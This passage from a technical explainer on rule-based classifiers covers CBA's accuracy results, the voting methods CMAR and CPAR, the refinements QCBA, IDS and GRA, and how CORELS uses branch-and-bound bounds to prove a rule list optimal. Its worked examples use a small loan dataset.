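| Auto (risk ratings of cars) | 50,236 | 3,969 | 54 | 27.2% | 19.9% |
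| Sonar | 57,061 | 1,693 | 37 | 21.7% | 29.8% |
| Hypo (thyroid disease) | 37,631 | 493 | 35 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 7,063 | 1,378 | 8 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Zoo | 52,198 | 2,049 | 7 | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Iris | 72 | 23 | 5 | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| Average of all 26 | 35,140 | 2,377 | 69 | 15.8% | 16.7% |

The program had a cap of 80,000 candidates. On 16 of the 26 datasets, it reached the cap before it had found every rule, so it would have mined more rules without the cap. In the table, only tic-tac-toe and iris stayed below the cap. Waveform reached it with only 9,699 rules because candidates that fail a threshold also count towards the cap.

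Since the generator works from short rules to long ones, the cap mainly excludes long rules. Liu and colleagues thought this mattered little, because accuracy had already begun to level off and the later rules had so many conditions that they were hard to understand. In Kliegr's later tests, raising the limit from 50,000 to 80,000 rules improved average accuracy by less than 0.1% and made the classifiers 5% longer.

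Pessimistic pruning removed 93% of the mined rules, while the average error rose only from 15.7% to 15.8%. The error changed more on some datasets, rising from 24.0% to 27.2% on Auto and falling from 24.3% to 21.7% on Sonar. Pruning did not make mining faster (6.44 seconds compared with 6.35), because the generator still extends the antecedents of deleted rules, but it leaves the builder fewer rules to sort and check. Hahsler and colleagues conclude that CBA can skip this step and use a standard version of Apriori.

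Liu and colleagues also ran CBA with rules that reached minconf but not minsup, to see whether the support threshold had removed useful rules. The average error was 15.6% with or without pruning, so these rare rules made almost no difference.

Across these four variants, CBA's average error was between 15.6% and 15.8%, about one percentage point lower than the 16.7% of C4.5rules. When C4.5rules used the same intervals as CBA, its error rose to 17.1%. Liu and colleagues report that CBA did better on 16 of the 26 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three. The choice of minsup may also have helped CBA a little. Liu and colleagues had seen in their experiments that CBA beat C4.5 once minsup was down to 1% or 2%, but they left C4.5 at its default settings. The experiment shows that a classifier made from mined rules could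 compete with one of the best-known programs of its time, but it is weak evidence that CBA was better.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on more cases by enlarging the datasets up to 32 times, to a maximum of 160,000 cases, and keeping them on disk. The running time of both the generator and M2 grew in proportion to the number of cases. This result does not show how running time changes with more attributes, which can make the number of candidates grow exponentially.

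The classifiers varied widely in length. Five of the 26 had 12 rules or fewer, and half had more than 45. The classifier for the German credit data has 172 rules, and 900 of the 1,000 cases are used for training in each round. A rule therefore captures about five training cases on average, even though a minsup of 1% means that each rule must classify at least nine of those 900 cases correctly. Rules higher in the list have already captured most of the cases that a typical rule describes. To apply the last rule to an applicant, a loan officer would first have to check that none of the other 171 fits.

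CBA's lists were generally longer than those of C4.5rules. Liu and colleagues did not consider this a problem because they intended the list only for classifying new cases. To understand the data, people were supposed to look for useful rules in the full set the generator had mined, which averaged 2,377 rules even after pruning.

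## How accurate is CBA, and have later methods improved on it?

In 1998, CBA was about one percentage point more accurate than C4.5rules. Two successors, CMAR (2001) and CPAR (2003), were designed to be more accurate than CBA by using several rules to classify each case. Later researchers worked on CBA's other weaknesses: its fixed intervals for numeric attributes, its long rule lists and the number of cases it leaves to the default rule.

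### CMAR: a vote among mined rules

CBA classifies a case by the first rule that fits, even if other rules with almost the same confidence predict a different class. Li and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who matches three rules. The rule with the highest confidence predicts a low credit limit. The other two have slightly lower confidence but more support, and both predict a high limit. CBA would predict a low limit from the first rule alone, while CMAR uses all three.

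CMAR mines its rules with a variant of FP-Growth and then removes many of them in three ways:

- it deletes a rule if another rule uses only some of the same conditions and ranks higher;
- it deletes a rule if a chi-squared test finds no positive association between the conditions and the class;
- it goes down the ranking as CBA does, but removes a training case only after several rules have covered it.

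The chi-squared test sorts the cases into four groups by whether they satisfy the rule's antecedent and whether they have its class. It compares each group's observed count O with the count E expected if the antecedent and class were unrelated, and adds up (O − E)²/E over the four groups. *A Novel Rule Weighting Approach in Classification Association Rule Mining* (Wang, Xin and Coenen, 2007) gives CMAR's cut-off as 3.84, which corresponds to the usual 5% significance level.

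In the loan table, "income high, so repaid" has observed counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4, and each expected count is 2.5. The chi-squared total is 3.6, so CMAR deletes the rule. Adding "debt = low" raises the total to 4.3, so CMAR keeps that rule. Adding "job = steady" as a third condition leaves only two cases that satisfy the antecedent, and the total drops to 2.5, so CMAR deletes that rule too. Only the six rules with two conditions pass.

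CBA removes a training case once one rule has covered it, while CMAR removes it only after four rules have. CMAR therefore keeps many more rules, so a new case is likely to match several. If the matching rules all predict the same class, CMAR predicts that class. Otherwise, it scores each rule, adds up the scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

The score can't simply be the chi-squared value, because that favours rare classes. In an example adapted from Li and colleagues, a bank has approved 450 of 500 credit applications. It rejected 18 of the 30 applicants without a job and approved 199 of the 200 with a degree. CMAR multiplies each rule's chi-squared value by its ratio to the highest value the rule could have reached with the same totals:

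| Rule | Confidence | Chi-squared | Highest possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job, so rejected | 60% | 88.7 | 287.2 | 27.4 |
| Degree, so approved | 99.5% | 33.4 | 37.0 | 30.2 |

An applicant with a degree but no job would be rejected on the plain chi-squared values but approved on the weighted scores. Li and colleagues chose the weighting formula because it worked best in their tests, and they concede it is hard to justify in theory.

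With no cap on the number of rules, CMAR was also faster than CBA on each of six datasets and used an average of 90 MB of memory, compared with 393 MB for CBA.

### CPAR: growing rules instead of mining them

CMAR still has to mine every rule that reaches the thresholds. Yin and Han, in *CPAR*, avoid this by building rules one condition at a time. Their starting point was FOIL, an older rule learner by Quinlan. For each class, the algorithm begins with an empty rule and adds the item with the highest gain. If p cases of the class and n other cases satisfy the rule before the addition, and p′ and n′ afterwards, then

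gain = p′ × [log₂(p′/(p′ + n′)) − log₂(p/(p + n))].

CPAR adds a condition to a rule only if the gain is at least 0.7 bits. Five of the ten loan applicants repaid. The condition "income = high" keeps four of them and one applicant who did not repay, for a gain of 4 × (log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5) = 2.7 bits. Adding "debt = low" keeps three who repaid and nobody else, for a further gain of 0.97 bits. A third condition gains nothing, so CPAR stops at two.

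At each step, CPAR follows the item with the highest gain and any other item whose gain is within about 1% of it, whereas an ordinary greedy learner would follow only the best item. In the loan table, high income, low debt and a steady job tie for the highest gain, so CPAR follows all three.

FOIL removes the cases a finished rule covers, whereas CPAR keeps them and multiplies their weight by two thirds. CPAR stops adding rules for a class when the total weight of its cases has fallen to 5% of the starting value. If the rules covered all cases equally often, each case would be covered by eight rules before CPAR stopped.

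To classify a new case, CPAR estimates the accuracy of each matching rule as (correct cases + 1) / (covered cases + number of classes). This formula, the *Laplace estimate*, penalises rules based on few cases. With two classes, a rule that is right in all three cases it covers gets 4/5, or 80%. CPAR then averages the five highest estimates for each class and predicts the class with the highest average.

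### The early results

Yin and Han compared five methods on 26 public datasets. One was RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995 that builds and prunes rules one at a time. These are the averages:

| Method | Accuracy | Rules | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5rules | 83.3% | – | – |
| RIPPER | 82.9% | 8 | 0.2 s |
| CBA | 84.7% | – | – |
| CMAR | 85.2% | 305 | 30.2 s |
| CPAR | 85.2% | 244 | 0.6 s |

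CPAR matched CMAR's accuracy in a small fraction of the time, but both were only slightly more accurate than CBA. CMAR was more accurate than CBA on 16 datasets, less accurate on nine and equal on one. CPAR was more accurate than CBA on 16, less accurate on eight and equal on two. If the methods were equally accurate, splits at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time for CMAR and 15% for CPAR. Half the datasets have fewer than 500 cases, and two of the smallest, with 57 and 148 cases, account for most of CMAR's average lead over CBA. Without them, that lead falls from 0.5 percentage points to 0.2.

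CBA beat C4.5rules on 17 of the 26 datasets, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six. Yin and Han's figures for C4.5, CBA and CMAR are identical to those of Li and colleagues, and the C4.5 figures also match the 1998 error rates exactly on at least eight datasets, including Sonar, Auto and Zoo. The three papers seem to rely on a single set of measurements for C4.5, so the 17 wins support the 1998 result less than they appear to.

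Kliegr cites a separate comparison from 2011, also on 26 datasets, by the designers of a newer method called FARC-HD:

| Method | Accuracy | Rules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 80% | 185 | 35 s |
| CMAR | 79% | 1,419 | 6 min |
| CPAR | 82% | 788 | 11 s |
| FARC-HD | 84% | 39 | 80 min |

Here CPAR is again ahead of CBA, but CMAR is not. FARC-HD, which uses fuzzy rules (a value can belong partly to two intervals), did best in its designers' own test. It had far fewer rules than CBA but took more than 100 times as long.

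CBA's ranking of rules does not seem to hurt its accuracy. Wang and colleagues ranked the same rules in different ways and classified each case by the first rule that matched it. They trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. Ranking by confidence, as CBA does, was more accurate than ranking by chi-squared on at least 15 of 20 datasets, and than ranking by the Laplace estimate on at least 14. On the mushroom data, accuracy was 99.2% with confidence and 49.4% with chi-squared. If CMAR and CPAR have an advantage, it probably comes from how they choose or combine rules, since the measures they use do worse when a single rule decides.

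### What voting costs

A lender who uses CBA can tell a refused applicant which rule decided the case. With CPAR and two classes, up to ten rules can contribute, and the outcome depends on which of two averages is higher, so an applicant may satisfy a rule for approval and still be refused. CMAR doesn't limit how many rules contribute, and its scores are harder to explain than a percentage of past cases.

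The lender could name the strongest rule on the winning side, but that rule alone might not have been enough to decide the result. The applicant also can't easily see what would change the result, since paying off a debt could affect several rules for each class. A rule in a list has unstated conditions too, but the applicant can check them by reading down the list, without any arithmetic.

If the reason for a decision matters, this is a large drawback to accept for a gain of half a point that may be due to chance. The drawback matters less if the classifier sorts large numbers of cases and nobody needs an explanation for each one.

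### Recovering what the intervals lose

CMAR and CPAR depend on fixed intervals for numeric attributes, just as CBA does. Kliegr's QCBA adjusts each finished rule to the original numbers in four steps:

- refit: move each boundary to the nearest value in the training data, without changing which cases the rule covers;
- prune: drop a condition if confidence does not fall;
- trim: cut off the edge of an interval if the rule is wrong about every case there;
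- extend: widen an interval one value at a time, as long as confidence does not fall.

The last step can also allow a temporary fall in confidence if further widening makes up for it. In Kliegr's small example about indoor comfort, a rule covering temperatures above 25 and up to 30 degrees and humidity above 40% and up to 60% is right in three of five cases. After QCBA changes the ranges to 22–31 degrees and 33–53%, the rule is right in six of eight.

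After these steps, some rules cover cases that other rules used to handle, so QCBA runs CBA's selection procedure again. On 22 datasets, QCBA reduced CBA's average list from 84 rules to 66, while average accuracy stayed at 81%. The 1998 results suggest that the intervals do limited harm, since C4.5rules lost only 0.4 points when it had to use them.

QCBA can also take the rules of a voting method, and it always returns an ordered list. In a demonstration on 100 iris flowers, it started with seven CPAR rules and a default and produced this list:

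- if the petal is 1 to 1.9 cm long, predict setosa;
- otherwise, if the petal is at least 5.2 cm long, predict virginica;
- otherwise, if the petal is at least 1.8 cm wide, predict virginica;
- otherwise, predict versicolor.

The list classified all 50 test flowers correctly, compared with 48 for the CPAR model. A difference of two flowers is weak evidence, and Kliegr chose the data split for demonstration. But across the 22 datasets, QCBA improved CPAR's accuracy by an average of 2% and removed 40% of its rules. QCBA both changes the boundaries and removes the vote, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Even so, the result suggests that CPAR's rules can be accurate without a vote.

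QCBA adds computing time. On average it takes about as long as building the CBA model, but the extension step can be very slow when an attribute has many distinct values.

### Shorter rule sets and the cases they miss

Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, addresses the length of CBA's lists by scoring a whole set of rules at once. The score has seven weighted parts, which reward accuracy and penalise large numbers of rules, long rules and overlap. The search guarantees a set that scores at least two fifths of the best possible. Kliegr argues that the result is really a list, because when several rules match a case, the highest-ranked one determines the prediction and so explains it.

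The IDS search is slow when there are many candidate rules. Tests on public datasets have sometimes limited IDS to 50 or 150 candidates, which may explain some of its poor results.

A short rule set can also leave most cases to the default rule. *Coverage* is the share of cases that satisfy at least one rule other than the default. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) found average coverage of only 35% for IDS and 31% for RIPPER. They propose two methods designed for high coverage with few rules.

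The first, GraphRules (GRA), takes its candidates from boosted trees, which are decision trees built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Building the trees also sets the cut points, so the numbers don't have to be divided into intervals separately. GRA discards candidates that are too long or not accurate enough. It then picks the rule that covers the most cases, deletes every rule that overlaps too much with it, and repeats until it reaches a limit of between three and 12 rules. The second method, GDY, penalises the average overlap instead of strictly limiting overlap, which makes it faster when there are many candidates.

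Antony and colleagues tested the two on ten public datasets and two sets of records from Alzheimer's research centres, ranging from 303 to 145,028 cases. GRA, GDY and IDS selected from the same candidate rules. DefragTrees, another baseline, simplifies a large collection of trees into a few rules.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Rules | Conditions in the longest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRA | 85% | 97% | 7 | 4 |
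| GDY | 84% | 91% | 7 | 4 |
| IDS | 82% | 35% | 8 | 4 |
| RIPPER | 80% | 31% | 7 | 5 |
| DefragTrees | 76% | 90% | 6 | 10 |

GRA was more accurate than IDS on all 12 datasets, usually by one or two points. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. GRA also stayed within three points of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on every dataset.

A classifier can be accurate even when its rules cover few cases. In Bank, a dataset of marketing calls, the IDS rules covered 10% of the cases, yet the classifier was right 89% of the time. Roughly 88% of the customers gave the same answer, so a default that always predicts that answer is nearly as accurate. RIPPER has low coverage partly by design, since it learns rules for the rarer class and leaves the common one to the default.

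The loan classifier shows how coverage can conflict with brevity. CBA's five rules cover nine of the ten applicants. Removing two of the "no" rules doesn't change any predictions, but the list then covers only five applicants. Four more refused applicants would learn only that no approval rule applied to them. Which list is better depends on whether people need a specific reason for each refusal or a model they can read quickly.

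### Comparisons with other learners

A later comparison with C4.5 and RIPPER used the same 22 datasets as QCBA. C4.5 and RIPPER were tuned for each dataset, while CBA kept its usual thresholds of 1% and 50%. CBA's lists, after QCBA had improved them, won on more datasets than either of the other methods, but the differences were not statistically significant. Because the lists had been improved, the result is only weak evidence about the original CBA.

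Newer studies often leave CBA out. Antony and colleagues did not include CBA, CMAR or CPAR among their baselines. Karabulut and colleagues used CBA in 2025 and 2026, but mainly to compare the miners that supply its rules.

Some recent work instead aims to find rules that stay the same when the data change slightly. In *MOSS*, Liu (2025, not the Liu behind CBA) compared three methods that predict a number by adding up weighted rules. Each method built sets of nine rules from five different splits of a dataset about galaxies. RuleFit, which selects rules for accuracy alone, explained 85% of the variation, but none of its rules recurred in all five splits. SIRUS, which selects for stability, explained 74%, and two of its rules recurred. MOSS, which balances accuracy and stability, explained 83%, and four of its rules recurred. CBA could also be unstable, since the way it breaks ties can change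 which rules it keeps.

The evidence on CBA's accuracy is mostly old and based on small datasets. It slightly favours CBA over C4.5, but the margin could be due to chance. Recent evidence comparing CBA with tuned boosted trees is even scarcer.

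## How does CORELS find the best rule list and prove it?

Unlike CBA, CORELS scores whole rule lists. It stops only when it has proved that no other list built from the same antecedents scores lower than the one it returns. It doesn't need to look at most of the lists, because it uses a few simple arguments to rule them out in large groups.

### The inputs and the objective

CORELS needs a class label for each training case, a collection of pre-mined antecedents and a penalty, λ. The labels come from two classes, although Angelino and colleagues say that the method extends easily to more. According to the CORELS page, the search receives each antecedent as a string of ones and zeros, without attributes such as income or debt. The string has one digit per training case, and 1 means that the case satisfies the antecedent. In the loan table, "income = high" is 1111100000 and "debt = low" is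 1110011000.

The search only has to choose the antecedents and their order, which together form the prefix, because the data determine the predictions. Each rule predicts the most common class among the cases it captures, and the default rule predicts the most common class among the remaining cases.

The score of a rule list is its *objective*, R:

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

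The default rule carries no penalty. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is penalised as much as misclassifying another 1% of the training cases, so it has to prevent more errors than that to be worth adding. The penalty is the same whether a rule has one condition or two. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes later methods that penalise the total number of conditions instead.

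Suppose the miner supplies every antecedent in the loan data with one or two conditions. There are six single items and 12 pairs, or 18 antecedents. The table gives the lowest possible error for each number of rules, and CBA's list for comparison:

| Rules | Error | Objective at λ = 0.05 | at λ = 0.10 | at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (default only) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
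| 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 (CBA's list) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

At λ = 0.05, the best list is CBA's list without its two unnecessary rules. It predicts "yes" for high income and low debt, then for high income and a steady job, then for low debt and a steady job, and otherwise "no". CBA's five rules make the same predictions, but the two extra rules add 0.10 to the objective that CORELS minimizes.

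Several rule lists can share the best score. These three rules have the same objective in any order, because they all predict "yes". The three opposite rules, which predict "no" and leave "yes" as the default, also have the same objective. So do some mixed lists, such as one that predicts "yes" for high income and low debt, "no" for low income and high debt, and then decides the remaining cases by whether the job is steady. In total, 30 lists tie at 0.15, and the order of the search determines which one CORELS returns.

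At λ = 0.15, one rule is best, for example "if income is high, predict yes; otherwise, predict no". This holds for any λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Above 0.3, no rule reduces the error enough to offset its penalty. Two rules are never the single best choice in this table, because the second and third rules each lower the error rate by the same amount, 0.1.

The same effect appeared in real data when Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on ten overlapping samples of the Florida records. With λ = 0.02, every sample gave the same single rule, which predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences. With λ = 0.01, the lists had two or three rules, and with λ = 0.005, they had three or four.

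### Why λ sets a minimum support

The penalty also determines how many cases a rule must cover. Deleting one rule from a list with the lowest possible objective lowers the penalty by λ, and the cases that the rule captured move on to later rules or the default.

In the worst case, the shorter list misclassifies all of these cases. But the deleted rule had already misclassified some of them, and those errors are not new. The error can therefore rise by at most the share of all cases that the rule captured and classified correctly. If that share is a, then

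R(shorter list) ≤ R(original list) − λ + a.

Every rule in an optimal list must capture and correctly classify at least a share λ of the training cases. If a rule's share were smaller than λ, deleting the rule would give a shorter list with a lower score, so the original list could not have been the best. The later rules may change their predictions after the deletion, but only where that reduces errors, so the shorter list would still score lower.

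The third rule in the loan list, for low debt and a steady job, illustrates the threshold. It captures only case 6, because the first rule has already captured cases 1 and 2. If we delete it, case 6 falls to the default, which wrongly predicts "no". The error rises by 0.1, and the penalty falls by λ. Deleting the rule therefore worsens the objective by 0.05 at λ = 0.05, leaves it unchanged at λ = 0.1, and improves it when λ is above 0.1.

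On the Florida records, with λ = 0.005 and 6,217 training cases, each rule in a CORELS list must correctly classify at least 32 people whom no earlier rule has captured. CBA's builder keeps a rule if it correctly classifies at least one remaining case.

A rule can pass this threshold and still be superfluous. One of CBA's superfluous rules, "income low, debt high: no", correctly classifies three of the ten applicants, far more than λ = 0.05 requires. Every rule on the five-rule list passes the support test, but CORELS rejects the list because a shorter one has a lower objective.

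The same argument applies before the search begins, when candidate rules are mined. A rule can't capture more cases than satisfy its antecedent, so an antecedent with support below λ can't appear in an optimal list, and the miner can safely skip it. This is the main difference from an ordinary minsup, which may remove rules that the classifier needs. The user still has to choose λ, but it has a direct meaning as the penalty for each rule in the list.

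Angelino and colleagues also prove an upper limit on support. An antecedent that holds in more than a fraction 1 − λ of the cases leaves so few for the rest of the list that it does little more than a default rule would. On the Florida records, they removed antecedents with a support below 0.5% or above 99.5%, which left 121 to 123 of about 130, depending on the sample.

The filter does not reduce accuracy, but it may not remove enough itemsets. At a minsup of 1%, the highest that λ = 0.01 allows, Karabulut and colleagues still got tens of thousands of itemsets from FP-Growth on the Chess data. A higher minsup would leave fewer itemsets, but the proof would not cover rule lists that use the excluded antecedents.

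This can happen by accident when software lets users set λ and the minimum support separately. A Python version of CORELS on DagsHub sets both to 0.01 by default. If a user lowers λ to 0.001 but leaves the minimum support unchanged, the search leaves out antecedents that hold in between 0.1% and 1% of cases, although some of them might belong in the best list. This version also limits antecedents to two conditions by default.

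### Ruling out every list that starts the same way

CORELS uses branch and bound, as CorClass does, but applies it to lists instead of single rules. It starts with an empty prefix and extends it one antecedent at a time. For each prefix, it calculates a *lower bound*, which is a score that no list starting with that prefix can beat:

b = share of all cases that the prefix captures and misclassifies + λ × number of rules in the prefix.

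The formula leaves out the errors of the default rule, since later rules might correct them. Later rules can't correct the prefix's errors, because they apply only to cases the prefix hasn't captured. Every longer list that begins with the prefix therefore keeps its errors and the penalty for each of its rules, so b can only stay the same or rise as the list grows.

With λ = 0.05, the prefix "income = high" captures five applicants and wrongly predicts "yes" for one of them. Its lower bound is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Once CORELS has found a list that scores 0.15, it can drop this prefix, because no extension of it can score below 0.15. This removes 290 prefixes of up to three rules: "income = high" itself, the 17 that add a second antecedent and the 272 that add a third.

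CORELS can often stop one step earlier. Extending a prefix adds at least one rule, so the objective of any longer list will be at least b + λ. Angelino and colleagues call this the *one-step lookahead*. Suppose CORELS has already found a list with an objective of 0.15. A prefix with two rules and no errors, such as "income high, debt low" followed by "income low, debt high", has a lower bound of 0.10, so that bound alone does not rule out extending it. But a third rule would raise the objective to at least 0.15, which is no better than the list already found, so CORELS does not need to extend the prefix.

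The penalty also limits the length of the list. With two classes, the default rule alone gets at most half the cases wrong, so the best objective can't exceed 0.5. If λ = 0.05, ten rules would cost that much even if they made no errors, so the best list has at most ten rules. In general, the limit is the best objective found so far divided by λ, rounded down. It falls as the search finds better lists:

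| Best objective so far | Most rules possible | Prefixes up to that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | about 178 billion |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1,106,821 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 78,661 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 5,221 |

These are the numbers of ordered selections from 18 antecedents, including the empty one. Finding a good list early therefore makes the rest of the search much shorter. The list that scores 0.15 makes no errors, so a better one would need fewer than three rules, which leaves only 325 prefixes to consider.

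CORELS can add fewer rules to a prefix that already makes errors. Suppose the best objective so far is 0.25 and each rule adds a penalty of 0.05. The prefix "income = high" has a lower bound of 0.15, which leaves a gap of 0.10. Adding two rules could at best equal the 0.25 already found, so CORELS needs to consider adding at most one.

### Different orders of the same rules

Reordering the rules in a prefix can change their predictions, but not which cases the prefix captures as a group. CORELS can therefore keep only the best order of each set of antecedents.

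The rules "debt high, job casual" and "income high" together capture seven applicants and leave cases 6, 7 and 8 for the rest of the list. If "debt high, job casual" comes first, the prefix makes no errors and its lower bound is 0.10. If "income high" comes first, it captures case 5 and wrongly predicts "yes", which raises the bound to 0.20.

Any rules added next apply to the same three applicants in both lists and make the same predictions for them. So for every list that starts with the worse order, the list with the better order and the same later rules scores 0.10 lower. CORELS can therefore drop the worse order and all its extensions. Angelino and colleagues call this the *permutation bound*.

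With 18 antecedents and lists of up to three rules, extending only the better order of each pair reduces the number of prefixes from 5,221 to at most 2,773. The antecedents form 306 ordered pairs, and CORELS evaluates all of them to find the better order of each pair. It then extends only 153, one for each unordered pair. Each can take any of the 16 remaining antecedents, which gives 2,448 prefixes with three rules instead of 4,896.

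The effect of the permutation bound grows quickly with list length, because ten rules have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Angelino and colleagues designed CORELS for problems with about 1,000 antecedents and lists of up to ten rules, which they consider roughly the longest list that people can interpret. At that size, the bound reduces the maximum number of prefixes by a factor of about 360,000, to about 10^24, which would still be impossible to check without the other bounds.

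A more general version applies to any two prefixes that capture the same cases, even if they use different antecedents. For example, the prefix "income high" captures cases 1 to 5, and so does the two-rule prefix "income high, debt low" and "income high, debt high". Both make one error, but the two-rule prefix is one rule longer, so CORELS could drop it. However, Angelino and colleagues compared only prefixes with the same antecedents in their experiments. They had not found an efficient way to use the general version.

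Angelino and colleagues also prove that if two prefixes capture almost the same cases, the best lists that start with them must have similar scores, apart from any difference between the prefixes' own bounds. CORELS does not use this result either, but they suggest that it could lead to faster approximate methods.

### Cases that no list can separate

The basic lower bound assumes that later rules might classify all the remaining cases correctly, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose we add an eleventh applicant to the loan table, identical to cases 1 and 2 except that this person did not repay. All three have a high income, low debt and a steady job, so every rule list must give them the same prediction and be wrong about at least one of them.

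Before the search, CORELS groups cases that satisfy exactly the same antecedents and counts how many in each group have the less common class. This count is the smallest number of errors that any rule list can make on the group. For each prefix, CORELS adds the unavoidable errors among the cases not yet captured to the lower bound. Angelino and colleagues call the result the *equivalent-points bound*.

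In the table with 11 applicants, the best list has the same three rules as before. It makes one error, so at λ = 0.05 its objective is 1/11 + 0.15, or about 0.241. Consider a prefix with two rules that predict "no", one for applicants with low income and high debt, the other for those with low income and casual work. It captures cases 7 to 10 without error, so its basic lower bound is 0.10. Adding one more rule would raise this to 0.15, still below 0.241. But the prefix has not captured the three identical applicants, and their unavoidable error of 1/11 brings the bound to 0.241. The prefix therefore cannot lead to a better list, and CORELS can drop it.

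Two cases can be equivalent even if the original records differ. If the user puts ages 23 to 25 into one interval, CORELS can't distinguish a person of 23 from a person of 25 by age. Wide intervals and few attributes therefore create many unavoidable errors.

The Florida data, for example, have two categories for sex, five for age and four for prior offences. They also have three yes-or-no attributes for juvenile crime, but one summarises the others, so only five combinations of these are possible. That gives at most 200 kinds of person for 6,907 records, or an average of at least 34 people per kind. Some people of each kind are likely to have reoffended while others did not. This limits the accuracy of any rule list, but it also makes the search easier, because CORELS can detect early that a prefix has no room to improve.

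### The prefix tree, the queue and the map

The bounds save time only if CORELS can calculate them quickly and keep track of what it has ruled out. In *Systems Optimizations for Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists*, Larus-Stone, Angelino and colleagues describe three data structures for this purpose.

The *prefix tree* stores the prefixes that CORELS has evaluated and not dropped. Each node holds an antecedent, and each path from the root is the start of a possible rule list, so lists that begin with the same rules share a path. A node also records the prefix's lower bound and predictions, and which extensions are still possible. FP-Growth also uses a prefix tree, but its paths represent training cases.

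This information lets CORELS build on its earlier calculations. Suppose it has evaluated "income high, debt low", which captures cases 1 to 3 without error and has a lower bound of 0.05. To add "income high, job steady", it combines two strings:

- cases not yet captured: 0001111111;
- cases with a high income and a steady job: 1101000000;
- cases with a 1 in both: 0001000000.

The new rule captures only case 4, who repaid, so it predicts "yes" and makes no error. The lower bound of the longer prefix is the old bound plus λ plus the new errors, or 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.10. A processor can combine many digits of such strings at once, but these operations still take up most of the running time, according to Larus-Stone and colleagues. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives the worst-case running time as the number of prefixes times the number of training cases.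 This time therefore grows in proportion to the number of cases, while more antecedents or longer lists can multiply the number of prefixes.

The *queue* contains the prefixes that CORELS still has to extend. When CORELS removes a prefix, it evaluates all its extensions together and adds the promising ones to the queue. It can process shorter prefixes first, but starting with those that have the lowest bounds is usually faster. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the order affects the speed of the search but not the best objective, if CORELS has enough time and memory to finish.

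Angelino and colleagues also tried ordering the search by *curiosity*, which is a prefix's lower bound divided by the share of cases it captures. It estimates the final score if later rules capture as many cases and make as many errors, on average, as the rules so far. "Income high, debt low" has a bound of 0.05 and captures 30% of the applicants, so its curiosity is 0.17. "Income high" has a bound of 0.15 and captures 50%, so its curiosity is 0.30. CORELS would extend "Income high, debt low" first because its curiosity is lower, and this is the right choice here. Using curiosity greatly reduced the running time on some small problems, but Angelino and colleagues did not establish that it helps in general.

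The *permutation map* stores the best order found so far for each set of antecedents. CORELS numbers the antecedents and looks up each set by its sorted numbers, so all orders of the same antecedents share one entry. If the set is new, CORELS adds the prefix to the map, the tree and the queue. If the map already has an order that is at least as good, CORELS discards the new prefix. If the new order is better, it replaces the old one, and CORELS deletes the old prefix and all its extensions from the tree.

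The map saves work but needs memory. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), the first published account of CORELS, reports that the map uses more memory than anything else when the search reaches long prefixes. The programmers later cut the map's size by about two thirds, mainly by storing the numbers and their order more compactly.

### The complete search on the loan data

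With 18 antecedents and λ = 0.05, the search is short enough to follow. We assume CORELS always extends the prefix with the lowest bound first.

| Step | Prefixes evaluated | Best objective afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the empty prefix | 1 | 0.50 |
| Add one antecedent | 18 | 0.25 |
| Extend the six rules that make no errors | 102 | 0.20 |
| Extend one prefix with two rules | 16 | 0.15 |

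The empty prefix has only a default rule, which is wrong for half the applicants. CORELS then tries all 18 antecedents. Six of them, such as "income high, debt low", each capture three applicants of the same class, so they make no errors and have a lower bound of 0.05. The other 12 each misclassify one applicant and have a lower bound of 0.15. The best lists with one rule score 0.25, so all 18 prefixes stay in the queue for now.

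CORELS starts with "income high, debt low" and tries each of the 17 other antecedents as a second rule. Adding "income high, job steady" leaves only case 6 misclassified, and the objective falls to 0.20. CORELS then deletes the 12 prefixes with a bound of 0.15, which are no longer worth extending because one more rule would raise their bounds to at least 0.20.

CORELS then extends the other five rules that make no errors. Each of the six has 17 extensions, which gives 102 prefixes with two rules. For each rule, nine extensions make an error and have a bound of 0.20, so CORELS drops them. The other eight make no errors and have a bound of 0.10. Of these 48 prefixes, 15 repeat another pair in reverse order. The permutation map removes these duplicates, and the remaining 33 go into the queue.

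All 33 prefixes have a bound of 0.10, so CORELS can take any of them next. Suppose it takes the prefix "income high, debt low" followed by "income high, job steady". One of the 16 possible third rules is "debt low, job steady", which removes the last error and lowers the objective to 0.15. The other 32 prefixes would each need at least one more rule, so none of them can lead to an objective below 0.15. CORELS deletes them all, which leaves the queue empty.

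The search has evaluated 137 of the 5,221 prefixes with up to three rules. It could take longer if the queue first returned a prefix that does not lead to a perfect list, such as one whose second rule captures only case 5. CORELS would then have to extend more of the 33 prefixes before finding the best objective.

Most of this work goes into the proof. CORELS can start from a list found by another method. If it started from CBA's list without the two superfluous rules, the best objective would be 0.15 from the beginning. CORELS would immediately drop the 12 antecedents with errors, but it would still have to extend the other six to show that no list is better. This would take 121 evaluations, only 16 fewer than before. On real data, too, CORELS usually finds the best list long before it can prove that no list is better.

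### Why an empty queue is a proof

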